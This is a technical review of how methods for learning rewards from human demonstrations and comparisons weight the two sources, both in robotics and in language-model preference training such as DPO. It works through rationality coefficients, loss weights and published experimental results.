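The formula leaves out the normalising sum in the demonstration likelihood. This is exact only if the sum is the same for every θ, for example when the features of the possible trajectories are spread evenly in all directions and every weight vector has the same length. Otherwise, the omission can change how a demonstration moves θ. In the kitchen, at θ = 1 and β_D = 1, the average safety score under the full likelihood is 0.66, so a demonstration of route B, which scores 0.5, pushes θ down by 0.16. The shortened formula pushes it up by 0.5. Subtracting 1 from every safety score would not change the full likelihood, but under the shortened formula a demonstration of A would then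 have no effect.

Without the normalising sum, β_D also becomes an ordinary loss weight, because tripling it has the same effect as tripling the number of demonstrations. With one feature and a feature total of 1 per demonstration, a robot with β_D = 1 assigns a probability of 73 per cent to the feature's weight being positive after one demonstration, and 95 per cent after three.

Palan and colleagues give comparisons a separate coefficient in the usual formula, then approximate that formula in the simplest version of DemPref. The approximate probability of an answer is 1 if the chosen trajectory has the higher reward under θ, and exp(θ·Δφ) if it doesn't. This approximation drops the comparer's coefficient, which amounts to setting β_C to 1. Palan and colleagues don't give a value for β_D in the main text, and refer readers to supplementary material and code for further experimental details.

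An experiment by Palan and colleagues nevertheless shows that too much weight on demonstrations can hurt learning. They simulated a car, a lunar lander and a robot arm, and ran the method eight times with zero, one or three demonstrations. One demonstration helped in all three tasks. To match the results from one demonstration and ten comparisons, a learner without demonstrations needed 30 comparisons for the car, 35 for the lander and 20 for the arm. Three demonstrations did better than one for the lander and, early on, for the car, but worse for the arm. They explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, so additional ones concentrated the prior further from the true reward. Since β_D works as a loss weight here, dividing it by three would have offset the larger number of demonstrations. They didn't report testing this in the main text, and used a single demonstration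 in their later experiments.

In a user study by Palan and colleagues, 15 people trained a real robot arm with two systems. One learned from five demonstrations, and the other from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Participants judged that the second system did the task better (p = 0.02). The researchers had chosen these amounts so that both systems would learn about equally well from simulated people, so the result suggests that real demonstrators, many of whom struggled with the keyboard controls, were less reliable than the simulated ones. The study didn't vary the coefficients.

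In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues extend DemPref. They use the same shortened formula for the prior and treat β_D as a hyperparameter, a setting that the designer chooses. They also give a theorem in favour of collecting demonstrations first. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but a robot that has already seen the demonstrations can choose better questions.

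The argument works for a single question. When the robot asks a series of questions, it picks the best next one each time without planning ahead, and a series chosen this way can be less informative than another. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that this strategy has no general guarantee, but their proof doesn't address the problem. The theorem also assumes that the robot will collect the demonstrations in any case and that its model of the demonstrator is correct, so it is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that demonstrations from a very noisy person may not be worth requesting. If β̂_D is too high, the robot will choose its questions using an overconfident prior.

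In their method, the assumed comparer model also affects how many comparisons the robot collects. The robot asks the question with the highest expected information gain minus cost, and stops when no question's expected gain exceeds its cost. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that A is better than C by one unit and that C is better than A by one unit. The expected information gain from asking about the pair is 0.16 bits if β̂_C = 1, but only 0.04 bits if β̂_C = 0.5. If a question's cost is equivalent to 0.1 bits, a robot that assumes β̂_C = 1 asks it and one that assumes β̂_C = 0.5 never does. A low β̂_C can thus reduce the influence of comparisons by preventing the robot from collecting them.

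### Demonstrations ranked above the agent's behaviour

LEOPARD, the method in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, trains on both sources throughout. It handles the demonstrator's enormous choice set by replacing it with the trajectories that the learning agent has already produced. Each demonstration counts as a choice over all of those trajectories, and over any demonstrations that the person ranked lower. Its probability is

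exp(β_j R(ξ_D)) / [exp(β_j R(ξ_D)) + Σ exp(β_j R(ξ))], with the sum running over the trajectories ranked below ξ_D.

A comparison uses the same formula with one trajectory in the sum. Each piece of feedback j has a coefficient β_j, which should be the same for feedback of the same type from the same person. Neither the training appendix nor the list of settings for each environment gives a value for it. The only value in the paper is β = 1, in a derivation about an alternative that the authors reject.

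The loss also has a normalisation step, which on average leaves every demonstration and every comparison with a loss weight of 1, as in the joint likelihood, whatever the batch sizes. The program draws separate batches of demonstrations and comparisons, and divides the loss of each batch by the number of time steps in its preferred trajectories. It then multiplies each result by that source's share of such steps in the whole dataset. With 10 demonstrations of 1,000 steps and 1,000 comparisons of 32-step clips, these shares are 24 and 76 per cent. The lengths cancel out because the division and the multiplication both use time steps.

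The balance still depends on the size of the choice set and the length of the trajectories. At β = 1, a demonstration needs a reward gap of 2.2 over one agent trajectory to get a probability of 90 per cent, but 6.8 over a hundred trajectories with equal rewards. A gap of 6.8 spread over 1,000 steps is only 0.007 per step, while a 32-step comparison needs 0.069 per step to reach 90 per cent. A small difference per step can therefore be enough to fit the demonstrations, while the comparisons determine the finer distinctions. This fits the authors' observation that the reward model separates demonstrations from agent behaviour more easily than it fits all the comparisons. LEOPARD also ranks demonstrations above the agent's future behaviour, so the ranking becomes false if the agent ever outperforms the demonstrator.

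The learned reward provably agrees with every ranking a person gave if the total loss is below log 2, or about 0.69. This guarantee is of little use when people's answers are noisy, because two opposite answers to the same question alone add at least 1.39 to the loss.

The experiments used four simulated tasks with 16 random seeds each. The tasks were two walking robots (Half Cheetah and Ant), Cliff Walking (a grid with a penalty along one edge), and Lunar Lander. One baseline learned first from demonstrations, using deep inverse reinforcement learning (DeepIRL), and then from comparisons. The other, Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences (AILP), combines an imitation loss with a comparison loss. The table shows the final true reward, using each baseline's best training setting for each task.

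| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, both sources | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| DeepIRL, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| AILP, both sources | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |
| LEOPARD, demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| DeepIRL, demonstrations only | 1,790 | 849 | −159 | 1,780 |

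When all three methods had both demonstrations and comparisons, LEOPARD beat both baselines by a wide margin, although it also received rankings of the demonstrations, which the baselines could not use. The sequential baseline did worse than DeepIRL with demonstrations alone in every task, and far worse in three. This may be partly because the runs with both sources used half as many demonstrations, but the size of the drop suggests that training on comparisons afterwards erased much of what the baseline had learned from the demonstrations.

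The results provide much less evidence about how LEOPARD should weight the sources. With both sources, it scored within one standard error of its demonstrations-only score in three tasks and about 1.9 standard errors below it in Lunar Lander. No experiment varied β_j. The simulated comparers were also very reliable in some tasks, because they chose with a coefficient of 1 applied to each game's own reward units. In Half Cheetah, where a trained agent earned about 5.7 per step, a comparer shown two 32-step clips that differed by 0.2 per step would choose the better one 99.8 per cent of the time.

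### One objective for every source

*MAVRL* combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops in one objective. It uses variational inference, which approximates the Bayesian posterior over rewards with a simpler distribution. The objective sums a log-likelihood term for each type of feedback, a penalty for moving away from the prior, and a term that keeps the learned rewards consistent with the learned Q-values. According to the paper, this approach "eliminates the need for manual loss balancing".

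Designers still have to choose the rationality coefficients, which remain in the likelihoods. The authors acknowledge this and suggest that a learner could infer them. In the experiments, β_C was 5, and β_D was 10 in the grid worlds and 5 in the other tasks. The simulated comparers applied their coefficient to average reward per step, which is equivalent to applying 0.5 to the total reward of a 10-step clip and 0.16 to that of a 32-step clip. The learner used the true coefficients. The example meant to show why hand-set weights are arbitrary, with one demonstration and 25 comparisons, also assumes that the coefficients are known.

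The objective also implicitly weights the feedback. As printed, it averages the log-likelihood within each feedback type, whereas the Bayesian posterior that motivates it requires a sum. The main grid experiments used one demonstration and 64 comparisons, so averaging gives the demonstration as much weight as all the comparisons together. In Lunar Lander, with 32 demonstrations and 256 comparisons, each demonstration has eight times the loss weight of a comparison. The pseudocode could instead mean a sum over each batch, in which case the weights would depend on the batch sizes.

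The weight on MAVRL's consistency term, λ_TD, also acts as a weight on demonstrations. MAVRL trains one network to predict rewards and another to predict Q-values. Comparisons train the reward network directly, but demonstrations train only the Q-value network and affect the reward network through the consistency term. If λ_TD were zero, demonstrations would not affect the learned reward, and the paper notes that they need a positive value. The researchers searched for λ_TD between 0.001 and 2, separately for each task and combination of feedback types, although they report that performance is stable over a broad range. In a later experiment, which gave every combination the same total amount of feedback, their search also included an "importance-weighting toggle" that they don't explain.

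The Lunar Lander results give a reason to doubt that a good balance emerges on its own. On a scale where 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, demonstrations alone scored 115.7, while all four types of feedback together scored 93.5. In the later experiment, the search also set the amount of each type, and the combined score rose to 112.4 with less than a third as much feedback. A better mix may explain the improvement. In the grid worlds, scores fell under the same procedure, but total feedback also dropped from 385 items to 64.

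*MAVRL* also directly tests the effect of wrong coefficients, in three grid worlds with ten runs each. Either the simulated comparers used a coefficient of 0.01 while the learner assumed 5, or the demonstrators used 0.1 while the learner assumed 10. The table shows the average score on the same scale.

| Feedback used | Coefficients | Cliff grid | Sparse grid | Trap grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | Correct | 59.2 | 80.0 | 78.3 |
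| Comparisons alone | β̂_C 500 times too high | 46.9 | 20.0 | 43.0 |
| Demonstrations alone | Correct | 80.4 | 95.0 | 46.5 |
| Demonstrations alone | β̂_D 100 times too high | 15.0 | 9.9 | 43.0 |
| All four types | Correct | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| All four types | β̂_C 500 times too high | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| All four types | β̂_D 100 times too high | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |

Other feedback made up for most of the damage from bad comparisons, but not from bad demonstrations. The paper calls demonstrations the structural weak point of the method. The implicit weights may explain this. If one misleading demonstration counts as much as all 64 comparisons, more reliable feedback cannot easily outweigh it. Repeating the test with summed likelihoods would show whether this is the cause.

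Like the test by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, this one made the feedback noisier and the learner's assumption wrong. With a coefficient of 0.01, a comparer who sees a difference of one unit in average reward chooses correctly 50.2 per cent of the time, so even a learner given the true coefficient would learn almost nothing from 64 answers. The errors were also all overestimates, far larger than a designer is likely to make, so the test gives little evidence about assuming 1 when the truth is 0.5, and none about underestimating a coefficient.

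### Averaging separate reward models

A designer can also train one reward model for each source and combine their predictions. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, did this with six kinds of simulated feedback, including demonstrations, comparisons and ratings from 1 to 10. They used datasets of 10,000 items for each type and environment. They turned demonstrations into comparisons by assuming that a person prefers each demonstration to the behaviour of a random policy. In their baseline, they assumed error-free feedback (β = ∞).

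These models scale their rewards differently. The ratings model learns rewards that add up to a score between 1 and 10 over a clip. The comparison model has no natural scale, and with error-free answers its reward differences keep growing until training stops. In a plain average, the model with the largest reward differences has the most influence, whether or not its feedback is the most reliable.

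Metz and colleagues tried both a plain average and one that weights each prediction by its inverse uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation of predictions across several versions of the same model. The main text does not describe a separate step for converting the rewards to a common scale, and *MAVRL*, which shares three of the authors, says that such approaches rely on heuristics to reconcile the scales. Dividing by a standard deviation partly solves the problem of differing scales. If one model's rewards all become ten times smaller, so does its standard deviation, so its weight becomes ten times larger and its contribution relative to the other models stays the same.

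Disagreement between versions of a model doesn't measure how reliable people are. If a large dataset contains a consistent error, every version can learn it, and their predictions will agree. Metz and colleagues mention poorly calibrated uncertainty as a possible limitation.

Another way to reconcile scales is to give every model's predictions the same spread, but this discards information about the size of the rewards. Suppose two features vary by the same amount but have true weights of 1 and 3, and each source provides information about only one of them. Rescaling both models to the same spread makes the features look equally important. If the rationality coefficients were known, a joint likelihood would recover the ratio of 1 to 3.

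The combined model matched the best single type of feedback in Half Cheetah, but did no better than the average single type in Walker2d, another simulated walking task. Preliminary tests suggested that combining selected types works better than combining all six. *MAVRL* compared its joint objective with a plain average of separate models. The joint method, using all four types of feedback, scored 100, 100 and 95.3 in the cliff, sparse and trap grids and 93.5 in Lunar Lander, while the averages scored 54.9, 94.1, 47.3 and 59.9. This favours learning one shared reward, but doesn't show that the joint method's weights were the best.

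The table lists where each method sets the balance and which tests bear on that choice.

| Method | Where it sets the balance | Value | Relevant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Order of training | No β_D during imitation | Human time with and without demonstrations |
| Palan and colleagues | β_D in the prior; number of demonstrations | β_D not in the main text; β_C is in effect 1 in the simplest version | Zero, one or three demonstrations |
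| Bıyık and colleagues | β_D in the prior; rule for ending the questions | β_D chosen by the designer | Order of the two sources |
| LEOPARD | β_j; size of the choice set | No number for β_j; loss weights equal | Different mixes of feedback, but not of β_j |
| *MAVRL* | β_C and β_D; averaging within types; λ_TD | β_C = 5; β_D = 10 or 5; λ_TD tuned | β̂_C 500 times and β̂_D 100 times too high |
| Metz and colleagues | Average of separate reward models | Equal weights or inverse uncertainty | Both averaging rules |

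## The coefficients implied by language-model training

Language models also learn from demonstrations and comparisons, usually in that order. In supervised fine-tuning, a person demonstrates an answer to a prompt by writing it, and training raises the model's probability of giving that answer. The choice set is every answer the person could have written. In preference training, a rater compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns from these choices how to score answers, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well.

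Fine-tuning alone, like the imitation phase in the Atari experiments, involves no reward and so no β_D. A coefficient appears when a method learns a reward from written answers or adds the fine-tuning loss to a loss on comparisons. Designers rarely choose its value, because another number in the formula determines it.

### Four numbers with similar names

Papers on language models use β or the word "temperature" for at least four quantities, one of which is the rater's coefficient, β_C. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formula for comparisons, in which β_C is 1.

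Another is the KL penalty, here called κ. Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus κ times the KL divergence between the model's policy π and a reference policy π_ref, which is normally the fine-tuned model. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. The best policy under this objective is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/κ) / Z,

where y is an answer and Z makes the probabilities sum to one.

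Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without a separate reward model. It has its own β, here called b. They solve the formula above for the reward, with b in place of κ, which gives r(y) = b·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + b·log Z. They then substitute this into the comparison formula. Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and the probability that the rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

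σ(b·log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − b·log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))).

Training adjusts the language model itself until this formula fits the raters' choices. In the derivation, b equals κ. However, a designer can change κ after learning the reward, but must fit the comparisons again to change b.

The sampling temperature, T, matters only when the finished model generates text. The program raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) to the power 1/T, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

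| Number | Where it enters | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| β̂_C | Fitting a reward to comparisons | Smaller reward differences from the same choices |
| κ | Reinforcement learning on a fixed reward | A model closer to the reference |
| b | Fitting the language model to comparisons | A model closer to the reference for the same choices |
| T | Generating text after training | More varied answers from the same model |

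Lowering T and lowering κ have different effects. Suppose the reference gives the worse of two one-token answers a probability of 80 per cent, and the better answer's reward is one unit higher. With κ = 1 and T = 1, the trained model gives the better answer 40 per cent of the time. Halving κ raises this to 65 per cent, because it gives the reward more weight relative to the reference. Halving T instead lowers it to 32 per cent, because the trained model already favours the worse answer and a lower T strengthens that preference.

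The notation is easy to get wrong. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines b as one over the KL penalty, but its loss matches that penalty only if b equals the penalty itself. For a penalty of 0.1, b is 10 under the definition and 0.1 under the loss.

### Why the scale of the reward matters

The scale of the reward matters for a language model trained with a KL penalty, but not for a robot that only looks for the best route. Training weighs the reward against the penalty, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving κ. Rafailov and colleagues therefore treat two reward functions as equivalent only if they differ by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, whereas Skalse and Abate's definition also allows any positive rescaling.

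A wrong β̂_C therefore changes the trained model even when comparisons are the only source of data. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference model and differ by one unit in true reward, with κ = 0.5. A model trained on the correct reward gives the better answer 88 per cent of the time. If the designer assumes half the rater's true coefficient, the learned reward gap doubles and the model gives the better answer 98 per cent of the time.

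Doubling κ would correct this error, and a designer who tunes κ by looking at the results may correct it without noticing. But a single κ cannot correct errors that differ between prompts. Suppose raters have a coefficient of 2 on arithmetic and 0.5 on poetry, and the designer assumes 1 for both. For the same true gap of one unit, the model gives the better answer 98 per cent of the time in arithmetic and 73 per cent in poetry, when both figures should be 88 per cent.

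### The implied ratio

Adding a plain fine-tuning loss to the DPO loss fixes the coefficient ratio β_D/β_C at 1/b. Rafailov and colleagues do not derive this result, but it follows from their equations. Suppose the people who write answers sample them from the ideal policy, π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/b)/Z. For two answers that are equally likely under π_ref, the odds of writing one instead of the other are exp(Δr/b), where Δr is the difference in their rewards, so β_D = 1/b. The comparison formula has β_C = 1, so the ratio is 1/b, or 10 when b = 0.1.

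To check this, let the writer have any coefficient β_D, so that the probability of an answer is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(β_D·r(y)). Replacing r(y) with the expression that DPO uses makes this proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 − bβ_D) · π(y)^(bβ_D).

The reference drops out only if β_D = 1/b, leaving π(y), whose negative logarithm is the plain fine-tuning loss. A designer gets this coefficient because it is the easy case to compute. Any other coefficient would require a different loss. With b = 0.1 and β_D = 1, for instance, the writer's probabilities would be proportional to π_ref^0.9·π^0.1, and normalising them would mean summing over every possible answer.

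At b = 0.1, if the reward gap between two answers is large enough for a rater to pick the better one 73 per cent of the time, a writer would favour that answer by odds of about 22,000 to 1. Conversely, if a writer favours one answer over another by 73 to 27, the loss implies a reward gap of only 0.1, and a rater would then pick the better answer 52.5 per cent of the time.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue for joint training in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, and their argument depends on this ratio. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback, fits one reward to both demonstrations and comparisons. They compare it with sequential training, which uses the demonstrations to produce the reference and then fits a reward to the comparisons. In their examples, two answers are equally good, so each should have a probability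 of 50 per cent. One source is large and evenly split, and the other is small and happens to split 6 to 4.

Li and colleagues give both sources the same coefficient in these examples. In their training loss, however, they keep the factor 1/κ for demonstrations but drop it from the comparison formula. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* does the same. Dropping the factor would only rescale the reward if comparisons were the only source, but with both sources it changes the ratio of the demonstration coefficient to the comparison coefficient from 1 to 1/κ. The last two columns repeat the examples with κ = b = 0.1 and β_C = 1.

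| Data | Sequential, equal coefficients | Joint, equal coefficients | Sequential, κ = 0.1 | Joint, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations (50–50), 10 comparisons (6–4) | 60% | 51% | 98% | 50% |
| 10 demonstrations (6–4), 100 comparisons (50–50) | 60% | 51% | 60% | 59% |

In the first row, the implied ratio strengthens the argument for joint training, because sequential training now turns a chance 6–4 split into near certainty. In the second row, ten demonstrations outweigh a hundred comparisons, so joint training no longer discounts the small sample, which weakens the argument for it.

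### Estimating a reward gap from rater agreement

The rate at which raters agree gives a rough idea of how large reward gaps are in practice. Suppose two raters have the same β_C and the same reward, make independent errors, and judge pairs that all have the same reward gap. If each picks the better answer with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of a therefore implies p = (1 + √(2a − 1))/2, and the log-odds of p equal β_C times the gap.

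| Agreement between two raters | Each picks the better answer | β_C × reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 0.96 |
| 70% | 82% | 1.49 |
| 80% | 89% | 2.06 |
| 90% | 95% | 2.89 |

Each assumption can fail. If half of the pairs are obvious and the other half are coin flips, raters agree 75 per cent of the time, the same as if every pair had a β_C × gap of 1.76. Raters with different tastes agree less often, so the estimate understates how consistent each of them is. A shared bias, such as a liking for long answers, makes the estimate too high, and the agreement rate alone is not enough to correct for it. Showing a rater the same pair twice, far enough apart that she has forgotten her first answer, would help to separate differences in taste from noise.

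### Whether people write answers this way

An agreement rate of 70 per cent makes the implied β_D hard to believe at b = 0.1. The typical gap, in units where β_C = 1, would be 1.49. A writer with β_D = 10 would then choose the better of two equally natural answers with odds of about 3 million to 1. If writers instead produced the worse answer one time in 20, β_D would be about twice β_C, and b would be about 0.5.

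The premise also requires that writers start from the reference model's distribution and tilt it towards higher reward, but people have their own habits of phrasing. Suppose a writer's answer has 100 tokens, each on average twice as probable for the writer as for the reference model. At b = 0.1, the loss treats this difference as a reward lead of 6.9 over an answer that is equally probable under both. This implies that a rater would prefer the writer's answer 99.9 per cent of the time, even if the two answers differ only in wording.

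The probability of a whole answer seems to depend heavily on things other than its quality. Yuan and colleagues found that, on a standard set of compared answers, a model already trained on preferences still gave the rejected answer the higher probability in about 45 per cent of pairs. Dividing by π_ref is supposed to remove such influences, but it can do so only if π_ref describes how the writer would write when indifferent between the answers.

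Another problem arises when the reference has already been trained on the same demonstrations. If fine-tuning worked perfectly, π_ref is the writer's policy, so exp(r/b) must be constant and the demonstrations count as evidence that the writer has no preferences. Li and colleagues show that in sequential training the final policy depends on the sum of two rewards, one implicit in the demonstrations and one learned from comparisons. The reference therefore already includes what can be learned from the demonstrations, and a second fine-tuning loss on the same data pulls the model back towards the reference.

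In many experiments, the demonstrations come from language models rather than human writers. For their smaller models, Li and colleagues used 10,000 preferred answers from a dataset of model-written pairs. For their larger ones, they used UltraChat, whose creators generated it through a commercial model's API, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*.

Preferred answers have a much lower coefficient than 1/b. Suppose the reference produces two answers equally often, one unit apart in reward, and a rater with β_C = 1 judges pairs of its outputs. A quarter of the pairs contain the better answer twice. Half contain both answers, and the rater picks the better one with probability 0.731. The better answer therefore makes up 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.731, or 62 per cent, of the preferred answers. That share implies β_D = 0.47, while the fine-tuning loss at b = 0.1 implies β_D = 10.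 If those pairs are also in the comparison data, the learner counts each of the rater's choices twice.

### Changing the loss weight and changing b

Designers usually control the influence of the fine-tuning loss with a loss weight, which does not change the implied β_D. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B equal probability, people write A 73 per cent of the time, and raters prefer A equally often. Suppose also that there are as many written answers as comparisons. A model fitted to the demonstrations alone would give A 73 per cent of the time.

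| b | Loss weight on fine-tuning | Share of A favoured by comparisons alone | Share of A favoured by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 88% | 77% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 73% |

In the first three rows, the sources disagree, and the weight determines which one dominates. Raising b changes what the comparisons favour, until at b = 1 the sources agree and the weight has no effect. Writers and raters have equal coefficients in this example, so b = 1 is the correct ratio. The joint result rises and then falls as b increases, because a larger b makes the comparisons pull it more strongly towards a less extreme target.

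Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe the difference another way in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization, adds a fine-tuning loss weighted by ηb to the DPO loss. They argue that b changes only the size of the gradient from each comparison, whereas η also changes its direction. This is right for a single comparison. Over a whole dataset, b also changes the relative sizes of the gradients and therefore where they cancel, as the table shows.

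The fine-tuning loss can also rule out bad answers that appear in no comparison, which no value of b can do. In an example from Liu and colleagues, there are three possible answers, and the only data are one comparison in which the first beats the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, so the model may still give half of its probability to the third answer, which is the worst of the three. Adding a fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer moves all the probability to the first. The losses differ in their choice sets, because a demonstrated answer competes with every other answer, while the preferred answer in a comparison competes with only one.

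Liu and colleagues therefore present the fine-tuning loss as a safeguard against errors in the learned reward, and its role in their theory is modest. For N comparisons, their guarantee sets both η and b roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the weight ηb shrinks roughly as 1/N. Because the comparison loss is an average, the fine-tuning term acts like a prior, with about the same total influence as a fixed number of comparisons, however large the dataset. In a joint likelihood, the influence of demonstrations would instead grow with their number.

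A designer who has answers written by people could estimate b instead of choosing it. She would fine-tune a copy of the reference on those answers, which the reference must not have seen, and compute log(π/π_ref) for every answer that raters compared. She would then fit one number for how closely the raters' choices follow the differences in log-ratio between the compared answers. This number would estimate β_C/β_D, which is b in this model. Morikawa and colleagues' second step does the same with real and hypothetical trips. Differences in wording would add noise to the log-ratios and pull the estimate towards zero, so a low value would not prove that writers are highly reliable. She could still choose a different κ for the final model, as long as she learns the reward first and optimises it separately.

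### Weights in published objectives

Methods that look similar can imply different coefficients. All the objectives below use β_C = 1, and w₁ is the weight that Li and colleagues put on demonstrations.

| Objective | Implied β_D | Loss weight on demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a fine-tuning loss | 1/b | w₁ |
| Regularized Preference Optimization | 1/b | ηb |
| Integrated Human Feedback, with a separate reward model | 1/κ | κw₁ |
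| Integrated Human Feedback, self-play version | 1 | w₁ |

The third row has an extra κ because the gradient that Li and colleagues print for the demonstrations lacks the factor 1/κ that differentiating the log-likelihood would produce. The self-play version treats each demonstration as a comparison in which the written answer beat one of the model's own answers. This lowers β_D to 1 but replaces the full choice set with a single alternative. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* recommends a similar loss for learning a reward from demonstrations, for the practical reason that the simpler linear loss is unbounded.

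Li and colleagues tested three small values of w₁ in the version that adds a fine-tuning loss to DPO. They used a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores over six benchmarks.

| w₁ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 63.46 |
| 0.001 | 63.80 |
| 0.0001 | 64.28 |

Their theoretical examples weight each source by its number of items, which would make w₁ about 3.4 for 208,000 demonstrations and 61,100 comparisons. They reported no test near that value. At b = 0.1, a weight of 0.0001 would give the average demonstration about a thousandth of the average comparison's initial effect on the model, so it is surprising that this setting beat plain DPO, which scored 63.19. The whole gain came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the changes on the other five roughly cancelled. A difference between training runs could explain the gain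 equally well.

Some designers want the opposite balance. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) puts a weight far below 1 on the DPO loss and leaves the fine-tuning loss at full strength, because the fine-tuning data define the main task. *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) adds a weighted fine-tuning loss on preferred answers to keep training stable. Neither purpose depends on how reliable the writers or raters are, so a weight chosen for either one is not an estimate of the coefficient ratio.
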